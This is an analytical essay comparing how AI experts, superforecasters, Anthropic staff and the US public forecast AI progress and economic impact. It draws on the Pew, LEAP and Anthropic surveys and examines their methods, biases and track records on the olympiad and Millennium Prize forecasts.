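Someone whose chatbot fails the car-wash question has good reason not to rely on it. She has almost no evidence about what the best agent can do with a large program, but she knows better than anyone at an AI laboratory whether AI has changed her own job.

A programmer who watches an agent reorganise a large program knows that it can do so, but not how much time it saves him. To measure that, he would have to compare tasks done with and without AI, for example by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use it. Even then he would learn little about work that computers can't check. The podcaster Rob Wiblin considers the gap between clean, checkable tasks and messy real-world ones among the biggest unresolved questions in AI forecasting. He describes experiments that try to measure this gap, including a real café and shop where AI managers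 deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Staff at AI labs are the first to know when a model has improved, but they cannot predict from the model how people will use it, as OpenAI's staff found with ChatGPT.

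## Forecasting panels: experts, good forecasters and the public compared

Karpathy and Shumer described what they and people like them had seen. To compare practitioners with the public as groups, researchers have to ask large numbers of both the same questions. The Pew Research Center did that in 2024 and published the results in April 2025.

### The Pew survey

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports Pew surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew recruited the public sample by drawing home addresses at random, and weighted the answers to match the adult population by gender, race, education, party and other traits. To find experts, it listed the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, looked for those living in the United States, and surveyed people who confirmed that they worked on AI. Some of the conferences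 covered business, policy or ethics, so some of these experts may never have built a model. Pew left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody has reliable figures on who works in AI, so the results represent only the experts who replied.

When Pew asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected a very or somewhat positive effect.

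Male experts were much more positive than female ones (63% against 36%). Judging from those figures, about three-quarters of the expert sample were men. If half had been women, the experts' total would have been about 50%, still far above the public's. But knowledge of machine learning can't easily explain a 27-point difference between men and women in the same field.

Pew's question measures approval more than significance. Its questions about employment come closer to measuring the size of AI's effect, and on those the public often expected more change than the experts did. For example, 64% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Truck driving was an exception, with 62% of experts and 33% of the public expecting job losses. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts like AI more than the public does, but not that they think it matters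 more.

### The same experts, counted twice

Stanford HAI's 2026 index, published a year after Pew's report, takes its comparison of experts and the public from Pew's 2024 fieldwork, according to a note in the chapter. It shows 73% of experts and 23% of the public expecting AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, with similar gaps for the economy (69% against 21%) and medical care (84% against 44%). Citing both reports as separate evidence therefore counts the same 1,013 people twice. Those people also answered before the release of DeepSeek-R1 and the coding agents that changed Karpathy's mind.

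The index also includes newer expert forecasts, but it misreports one of them. Its opening summary says that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030. The forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert said 18%, the figure the index itself gives a few pages later. The public's median was 10%. The experts' actual forecast is therefore a little less than twice the public's, while the figure in the summary is eight times the public's.

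### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, the panel behind that forecast, asks its members to estimate probabilities and quantities rather than say whether they approve of AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys in 2025: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The computer scientists are eminent, and more than half are professors. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Arvind Narayanan, who developed the view of AI as a normal technology, is one of the paper's many authors.

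The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence services. The institute pays prizes for accuracy on questions it can score, which gives people a reason to say what they believe. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

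People with strong views about AI may be more likely to join such a panel. Of the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of participants. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and its main results hardly changed.

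### The Technological Richter Scale

LEAP's broadest question uses a scale that the statistician Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. The scale is roughly logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so each level represents a multiple of the impact of the level below. Panellists divide 100% among levels 5 to 10 according to how likely they think AI is to be at each level at the end of 2040.

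In summer 2025, experts gave AI a 63% chance of being at least a "technology of the century" (level 8), like electricity or the car. The public gave it 43%. For at least a "technology of the millennium" (level 9), the figures were 32% and 22%. These figures compare how significant each group expects AI's social impact to be. Unlike Pew's comparison, this one doesn't depend on whether anyone welcomes that impact.

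The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and summarised each group's answers as a mean level. The mean is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability, as the table shows for the experts. The institute published probabilities for only the top three levels. The table's figures for the bottom three are one possible split of the remaining 30% that gives the published mean of 8.06.

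| Level | Example | Probability | Level × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 1.10 |
| 9 | Agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 2.16 |
| 8 | Electricity, cars | 35% | 2.80 |
| 7 | Credit cards, social media | 22% (assumed) | 1.54 |
| 6 | The video recorder | 6% (assumed) | 0.36 |
| 5 | A leading brand of windscreen wiper | 2% (assumed) | 0.10 |
| Total | | 100% | 8.06 |

(The match is approximate for another reason: the mean covers only people who answered in both years, while the probabilities cover everyone who answered in 2026.)

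Two groups with similar mean levels could disagree greatly about how much is at stake. A panellist who is certain of level 8 has the same mean as one who thinks AI is equally likely to end up at level 6, like the video recorder, or at level 10, altering the fate of the planet. The logarithmic scale makes the possible disagreement larger. If each level had ten times the impact of the one below, about 80% of the total impact the experts expect would come from the 11% chance they give to level 10.

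The movement of the means is more informative than their exact values:

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2025 the superforecasters' answers were about halfway between those of the experts and the public. By spring 2026 their gap with the experts had halved, while their gap with the public, whose answers had barely changed, had doubled. Even so, 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer. These changes came before the mathematical proofs of the autumn.

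### Economists and computer scientists agree

In LEAP's first three surveys, different kinds of expert rarely differed significantly in how fast they expected AI to progress. The surveys contained 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant faster progress. Comparing every pair of the four kinds of expert on each forecast gives 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%. These results give little support to the idea that training in machine learning makes people expect more of AI, which would lead computer scientists to forecast faster progress than economists or policy specialists.

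Each group had only about 60 to 100 members, so the tests could have missed moderate differences, though they would probably have detected large ones. The results don't support the common belief that economists are the sceptics and company employees the enthusiasts. They are also some evidence against self-interest as an explanation, because people who work in the industry have more to gain from optimism than think-tank researchers do. This evidence is weak for the leading laboratories, however, because most of the industry group worked elsewhere.

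Like the public, superforecasters usually have no training in machine learning. In 69% of the 68 forecasts, the researchers could not distinguish them from the experts, while in 26% they expected less progress and in 4% more. With only 60 superforecasters, failing to find a difference is fairly weak evidence that the two groups agree, and some differences were large. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%, lower even than the public's 12%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public.

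By 2026, the forecasts of experts and superforecasters were closer. The institute asked when a majority of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which it defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

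### How large the gap with the public is

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts, more in 21%, and about the same in the rest. Many of these differences may be small, because with 1,400 people in the public sample even a small difference counts as statistically significant.

Cliff's δ is a better measure of the size of the difference. Across all possible pairs of an expert and a member of the public, it is the share in which the expert gives the faster forecast minus the share in which the expert gives the slower one. It averaged 0.16, which means that, if there were no ties, the expert would give the faster forecast in 58% of pairs. Someone guessing from a single forecast whether it came from an expert or a member of the public would therefore do only slightly better than chance. Between experts and superforecasters, δ was 0.098, so the expert would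 give the faster forecast in about 55% of pairs, again assuming no ties.

Experts disagree with one another far more than the average expert disagrees with the average member of the public. A quarter of the experts expected generative AI to assist with at most 9% of work hours in 2030, and another quarter expected at least 30%. One expert wrote that there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the panel's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

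### What this does to the training explanation

These results cast some doubt on the idea that practitioners expect more of AI because they understand machine learning, since economists and superforecasters share the experts' higher expectations without being trained in it. But LEAP's economists are not typical of their profession, because the institute looked for people who publish on AI or attend conferences about it. The expert groups all follow AI closely, which may matter more than being able to build it.

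The panel's data are evidence against another possible explanation, that general forecasting skill leads people to the experts' view. The institute had accuracy scores for 832 members of its public sample from an earlier project, where they forecast things like temperatures and share prices. It compared the AI forecasts of the more accurate half with those of the less accurate half. The two groups' forecasts were indistinguishable half the time, and in the remaining cases the better forecasters were slightly more likely to expect less progress. Superforecasters may differ because they spend so long on each survey and look things up.

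A weaker form of the training explanation could still be true. Economists and superforecasters read what machine-learning researchers write. If the researchers learned something from building models and the rest of the panel learned it from them, the groups would agree even though only the researchers had learned it firsthand. LEAP can't rule this out, because it records people's beliefs and the reasons they give for them, and those reasons often come from the same few sources.

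### The scenario question

The pattern reversed on one question, for which the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The public gave the rapid scenario 26%, and the experts gave it 23%. In that scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels, condenses years of research into days or weeks, and outperforms every freelance programmer.

It is unclear what those percentages mean. The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but it had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, which is a forecast of other people's opinions. The blogger titotal pointed this out while following up an error that Yarrow Bouchard had spotted.

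The two can differ a good deal. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

She would answer 36% although she believes the figure is 23%. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out during the survey, and the question was more than three pages long. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people probably answered one question and some the other, so the results can't support a comparison between experts and the public.

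The institute corrected the wording of its paper. It defended the question by arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone judges whether it happened, and it noted that its main findings are based on many other questions. titotal accepted both points but wanted the institute to also ask people directly what they believe, which would have taken one extra line.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. Sceptics who expect less than that still have to divide 100% among the three scenarios, so their answers can make them look more optimistic than they are. The objection is strongest for the robots. The slow scenario's programming tasks, which take a person about eight hours, look much less ambitious now than they did in 2025.

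### An unusually engaged public

LEAP's public sample has a different weakness, because the institute invited people who had taken part in its earlier studies, some of which required weeks of effort. It then weighted their answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party. But weighting can't correct for a trait that the census doesn't record, such as willingness to spend half an hour making forecasts for $8.

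Pew's question offers a rough check because LEAP asked a similar one in spring 2026. Among LEAP's experts, 57.5% expected a good effect, close to Pew's 56%, but 42% of its public did, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. The two surveys were nearly two years apart and may have offered different answer choices, but public sentiment was still more negative than positive in the October 2026 survey that Berkowitz reported. The most likely explanation for most of the difference is that LEAP's public is unusual.

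If so, the panel probably understates the gap in approval between experts and ordinary adults. It is harder to say whether the panel also understates the gap in expected impact.

### Olympiad gold

Forecasts for 2040 can't show who is right about AI yet, but some earlier forecasts can now be checked. In summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Among other things, it asked AI experts and superforecasters when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school mathematicians have nine hours to solve six problems. The experts' median year was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

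*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a gold-medal result. The experts had therefore predicted gold about five years too late, and the superforecasters about ten. The experts had given gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. On the measure of surprise used earlier, that is about 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 for the superforecasters.

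Here the AI experts were clearly closer to the outcome, though both groups were badly wrong. This was a single event, and the tournament had only a small sample of AI experts. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the experts were more optimistic about AI generally, and that both groups significantly underestimated progress by 2025.

### The Millennium Prize problems

LEAP's experts had the advantage of knowing about the olympiad result when they considered a much harder test, in the panel's second survey. The 10% chance they gave AI of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, or substantially helping to, was only the median. Their answers for that year and later ones varied widely:

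| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts | Median expert | Highest quarter of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% or less | 10% | 20% or more |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more |
| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more |

Panellists who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of about 4% a year. If that rate continued and AI helped with every solution, the chance of an AI-assisted solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were almost exactly the same as these. Some panellists evidently relied on other arguments, but as a group the experts expected that, in the near future, problems would be solved with AI's help at little more than the old rate.

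Forecasters who gave high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 18 months. Those who gave low estimates mostly ignored or distrusted such statements. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

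The question was settled a year later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that it can, because the equations can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed grows without limit, in a finite time. In the proof, a vortex stretches as it spirals inward, and its core shrinks while it spins faster. Hassabis's supporters had correctly predicted which problem would be solved and were almost right about the date, but they had expected a different company to solve it.

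The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It concerns how closely a standard formula can estimate the number of primes below a given number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the formula is off by no more than about 1.1 million. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that day.

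### Who was closer

The right forecast to score is the one for 2027, because a success in 2026 is consistent with a forecast of 60% by 2040. The median expert gave only a 10% chance of success by the end of 2027. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about the middle of 2038, nearly 12 years after OpenAI's proof.

Individual experts did much better or worse than that. The Navier–Stokes proof carried about 5 bits of surprise for experts who had given it a 3% chance, and 1.2 bits or less for the most confident tenth, who had given it at least 44.5%.

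Knowledge of AI gave no visible advantage this time. Stanford HAI's chart of the forecasts shows that experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and that the public's median for 2030 was, if anything, slightly higher than the experts'. The experts were more accurate than the other groups about olympiad gold, but at best equally accurate about the Millennium problems.

Some of the low forecasts reflected the rules for resolving the question. The Clay Mathematics Institute must report that someone has found a solution, and a majority of five mathematicians must agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Several panellists said this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet, however good AI became. Their forecasts for 2027 could therefore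 prove correct even if they were wrong about what AI could do.

The Navier–Stokes proof should easily meet the test of substantial help, because an OpenAI system produced it. Quanta Magazine described the result as "not without controversy" in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) because credit for it is disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was released, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models.

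A person played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). Claude's help still sounds substantial.

### Insiders who were surprised too

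OpenAI's own researchers were surprised by the Navier–Stokes result, although they had access to the model. On 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, they set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The company ran up to 10,000 copies of the model at once, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours.

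This weakens the idea that practitioners forecast better because they have access to stronger models. Brown's team knew from their access that the model was good at mathematics, which was enough to justify spending millions of dollars on the attempt, but they had to run it to find out how good. A year earlier, LEAP's panellists, who had no such access, were debating whether models of this general kind could do original mathematics at all.

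### Forecasts that were too fast

One would also expect cautious forecasters to look worst in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. In other areas, forecasts have often predicted too much progress. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the boldest public predictions about AI, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The other four were Hinton's about radiologists, Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

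Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a poor sample, and a forecaster can miss by weeks or by decades. If Karpathy is right that coding agents began to work in December 2025, Altman's miss was narrow for programmers. But three of the four failed predictions were largely about how much AI would change people's jobs. LEAP's experts had been sceptical of company leaders on those grounds, and one paraphrased an old saying that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it."

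## Anthropic's 2026 survey of its staff and US adults

Few members of LEAP's industry group worked at the leading laboratories, so the panel couldn't show how far laboratory staff differ from everyone else. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. They wanted to know whether disagreement about AI's effect on the economy comes from different expectations of how fast AI will improve or of how quickly better AI changes real work.

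### How Anthropic recruited the two groups

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes its design. Anthropic polled its staff in all departments from 9 to 12 August, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed US adults from 11 to 23 August. The questions covered what AI can do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it saves and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. Half the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered about 2030.

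The adults had signed up for an online panel, whereas Pew had drawn home addresses at random. The researchers weighted the adults' answers by age, sex, race, education, region and household income, but said some differences may remain. The panel leaves out people who don't use the internet. They probably expect less of AI than average, so the survey may understate the gap between the public and the staff. The researchers did not weight the staff's answers, so a department that replied in large numbers counts for more.

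The public could answer "don't know", but staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of that question's results. In the published results, 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If 21% of the public had answered "don't know" to this question, counting them all as doubters would lower the public's figure to about 31%, and counting them all as expecting the discovery would raise it to about 52%, still far below the staff's.

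### Similar views of the present

Anthropic asked its staff and US adults when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Park reports that the two groups judged AI's present abilities similarly but differed about its future abilities.

That is surprising given Karpathy's account. If much of the public judges AI by weak free chatbots, the public should rate today's AI much lower than people who use the best models all day do. The list may be too coarse to show the difference, since a person can agree that AI writes emails as well as an expert without having seen an agent reorganise a large program.

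The staff may still have reason to expect faster progress, because they have watched their own work change. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they said they used Claude for 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Someone whose use of AI has doubled in a year will probably expect more progress by 2030 than someone whose job has stayed the same, even if the two agree about what AI can do today.

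Public opinion can also change. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions between 17 and 24 September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. If at least 3,000 people answered that question each time, chance would typically shift the difference by about 1.3 percentage points. Weighting makes the true margin somewhat larger, but the rise is probably real. OpenAI's publication of its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September may explain the rise, though answers to most questions hardly changed.

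That November, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the staff's answer look better than the public's. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few discoveries in any science are harder. The proof is much weaker evidence on the survey's other questions, because a computer could check it.

### Different jobs, different answers

On average, employed US adults expected AI to be able to do tasks that take up 28% of their working time by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of employed US adults.

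People's answers about their own work could all be correct, because they are describing different jobs. A nurse who expects AI to be able to do a quarter of her work may have the same view of AI as a programmer who expects it to do three-quarters of his. The question about a Nobel-level discovery is a fairer comparison because both groups are forecasting the same thing. Differences between jobs can't directly explain the gap in those forecasts, although a programmer may expect more of AI in science because he has seen what it does to programming.

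The same problem affects the answers about time saved. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that AI cuts the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff may have better tools and more practice, or more of their tasks may be easy to hand over to AI.

They may also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Anthropic cited that trial in its report on the 132 engineers and warned that their reported time savings might reflect biased perception. Firmer evidence that AI has changed work at the company comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company was also closing more sales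 per salesperson and processing more contracts, so the gains extended beyond code.

### The same link to unemployment

Among both Anthropic staff and US adults, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. Zhou's newsletter summary, *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (2026), describes this relationship as having nearly the same slope in both groups. DoNews' machine-written brief, *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), gives the expected unemployment rate in 2030 as more than 12% among staff and 8% among the public.

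The two groups differ by 47 points in expected automation and by about 4 points in expected unemployment. As a rough estimate, if both groups lay on a single line, each extra 10 points of expected automation would go with a little under 1 extra point of expected unemployment.

Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ because they have experienced AI's capabilities differently, and that they don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. Similar slopes are some evidence for the second claim. If the lines are also at a similar height, an employee and a member of the public who give the same answer about their own job differ less about unemployment than the overall figures suggest.

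But both groups would show an upward slope even if nobody had a theory of unemployment, because some people give high numbers to any question that asks for a percentage and others give low ones. People could also agree about jobs but disagree about how much AI will increase output, which matters more for economic growth.

### How the researchers calculated growth

The researchers used each person's answers to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if those answers were right. They did this with the model behind a set of scenarios that Anthropic had published in September. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, summarises the scenarios:

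| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks that use AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% larger | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% larger | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% larger | Nearly 12% |

The median answers imply growth of 5.4% a year among the public and 17.1% among employees. At a steady 5.4%, an economy doubles in about 13 years, compared with a little over 4 years at 17.1%. In the September repeat, the public's figure was 5.6%.

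Even the public's answers imply a boom by the standards of ordinary forecasts. GDP in the substantial scenario grows by an average of only about 4% a year between the start of 2026 and the start of 2030. In the extreme scenario it grows by an average of a little over 9%, with faster growth in the final year. The staff also expect unemployment close to the extreme scenario's, which Brown says has no historical precedent. Outside forecasters disagree at least as widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites published estimates that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth.

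The study's appendix breaks down the difference in implied growth, and beliefs about time saved contribute the most. A simple calculation, much cruder than Anthropic's model, shows why they matter so much. Suppose AI helps with a share s of working time, and those tasks then take a fraction f of the time they took before. The old amount of work now takes 1 − s × (1 − f) of the hours, so output per hour becomes

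1 / (1 − s × (1 − f))

Using the survey's averages for s gives these increases in output per hour:

| Share of working time | Tasks take three-quarters of the time | Tasks take a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 8% | 27% |
| 75% | 23% | 129% |

The estimated gain in output depends on how much of a job AI can do multiplied by how much time it saves on that work. Output rises modestly if AI can do most of a job but saves little time on it, or if it saves a great deal of time on a few tasks. Someone who is optimistic about both, as many of the staff are, will estimate an enormous gain.

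This complicates the study's conclusion. Time saved is something people experience, as the conclusion requires, but it is also part of how capability turns into output. If staff and the public disagree most about time saved, they disagree about an economic question, even if they agree about unemployment.

The calculation also leaves out anyone who did not answer every question it uses. It covers 3,259 of the adults, about three-fifths of those asked about 2030, and about four-fifths of the staff. Adults with an opinion on every question probably follow AI more closely than the rest.

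### What people say when asked about growth directly

Few people think about the economy by multiplying task shares by time savings. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked five groups, including employees of AI companies and the general public, to forecast economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, only slightly above the usual forecasts of about 2%. All five groups also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030.

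That is far from 17.1%. The surveys are not directly comparable. Karger and colleagues collected their answers between October 2025 and February 2026, when many programmers were only starting to trust coding agents, and employees of other AI companies may expect less than Anthropic's do. But the public's figure also more than doubles, from 2.5% to 5.4%, and few members of the public work with coding agents, so part of the difference probably comes from the method. People asked about growth may think of obstacles that the questions about tasks don't bring to mind, or they may give a number close to what they have heard before. Brown points out that the scenarios behind the model exclude some obstacles, such as recessions and political opposition to data centres.

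Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. Sacher and colleagues found something close to the opposite when they compared staff with the public. Both results can be true because the studies compared different groups. Two economists may share a forecast of AI's abilities and still disagree about growth. An engineer and a shop assistant may already disagree about AI's abilities.

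### Believers, shareholders and colleagues

A companion article listed on Anthropic's *Economics* page is titled "Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future". A single survey of people who already work at Anthropic can't establish that causal claim.

People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at a company trying to build such AI. This self-selection could produce the whole gap even if nobody changed their mind after joining. Anthropic is an extreme case, since its founders built the company around the fear that AI could end humanity. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a workforce that includes "true believers", effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls", who hope to profit when the company sells shares to the public. This last group may have joined with weaker convictions about AI, but they too had reason to think it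 would succeed.

Staff have a financial motive to keep believing that AI advances are significant. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November, less than four weeks after it published the survey. By the end of that month it was a public company worth $1 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had already noted that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors.

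Self-interest explains some answers better than others. A forecast of 12% unemployment is poor advertising, although investors might value a product that can replace so many workers. People with a financial stake don't always exaggerate, either. OpenAI's staff had one in 2022 and badly underestimated ChatGPT.

Colleagues also influence one another. Staff hear the same talks, read the same internal messages and see the same early results, so their 1,334 answers are not independent. Their agreement about a Nobel-level discovery was 91%, whereas LEAP's experts disagree widely. The staff's agreement could come from evidence that outsiders haven't seen, or from a shared opinion that few people at work challenge.

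People at Anthropic disagree somewhat about AI's effect on jobs, at least in emphasis. In June 2026 Dario Amodei said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Soon afterwards Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the survey study, wrote that the company's economists "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far, as Fortune (2026) reports. Both could be right, since McCrory was describing the effects to date and Amodei was talking about the future. The staff's forecast is closer to Amodei's warning.

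Working at Anthropic is also unusual. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Much of the work is code, and the company is young enough to have organized its other work around agents from early on. DoNews reports McCrory's estimate that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy. That is plausible for software firms, but hospitals may never come to work the way Anthropic does.

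Even Anthropic's own experience gives reasons for caution. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for a person cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. If human attention limits output at the company best prepared for agents, it will probably limit output elsewhere too.

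### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Anthropic could measure self-selection by asking applicants the same questions before they join and again a year later. Suppose 85% of successful applicants already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 91% did after a year. Working at Anthropic would then account for at most 6 points of the 52-point gap between staff and the public. If about 50% had expected one when they applied, experience, money or colleagues would have to explain most of the gap. People who turned down an offer would be a useful comparison group, because they would have seen the same public news during the year.

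The researchers could account for differences between jobs by comparing Anthropic's lawyers and recruiters with lawyers and recruiters elsewhere. The staff poll covered all departments, so the Anthropic data for this comparison may already exist.

An experiment would be the best way to isolate the effect of experience. Researchers could randomly choose office workers with no shares in an AI company and no colleagues at one, give them training and six months with the best agents, and compare their expectations with those of workers who did not get the agents. If their forecasts rose most of the way towards the staff's, the study's conclusion would be much more convincing. Separating the influence of money from that of shared opinion would be harder, but programmers at a bank who use agents all day do much the same work as many of Anthropic's staff, without the financial stake or the company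 culture.

Some weaker evidence already favours experience as the explanation. Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months, after stronger models came out, and self-selection can't easily explain a change in one person. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the Claude users who reported the largest gains in speed were also more worried about AI displacing workers. Few of these users can be Anthropic employees, since the company has far fewer than 81,000. But they chose to use Claude and judged their own speed, so people who already expected a lot from AI may have reported larger gains.
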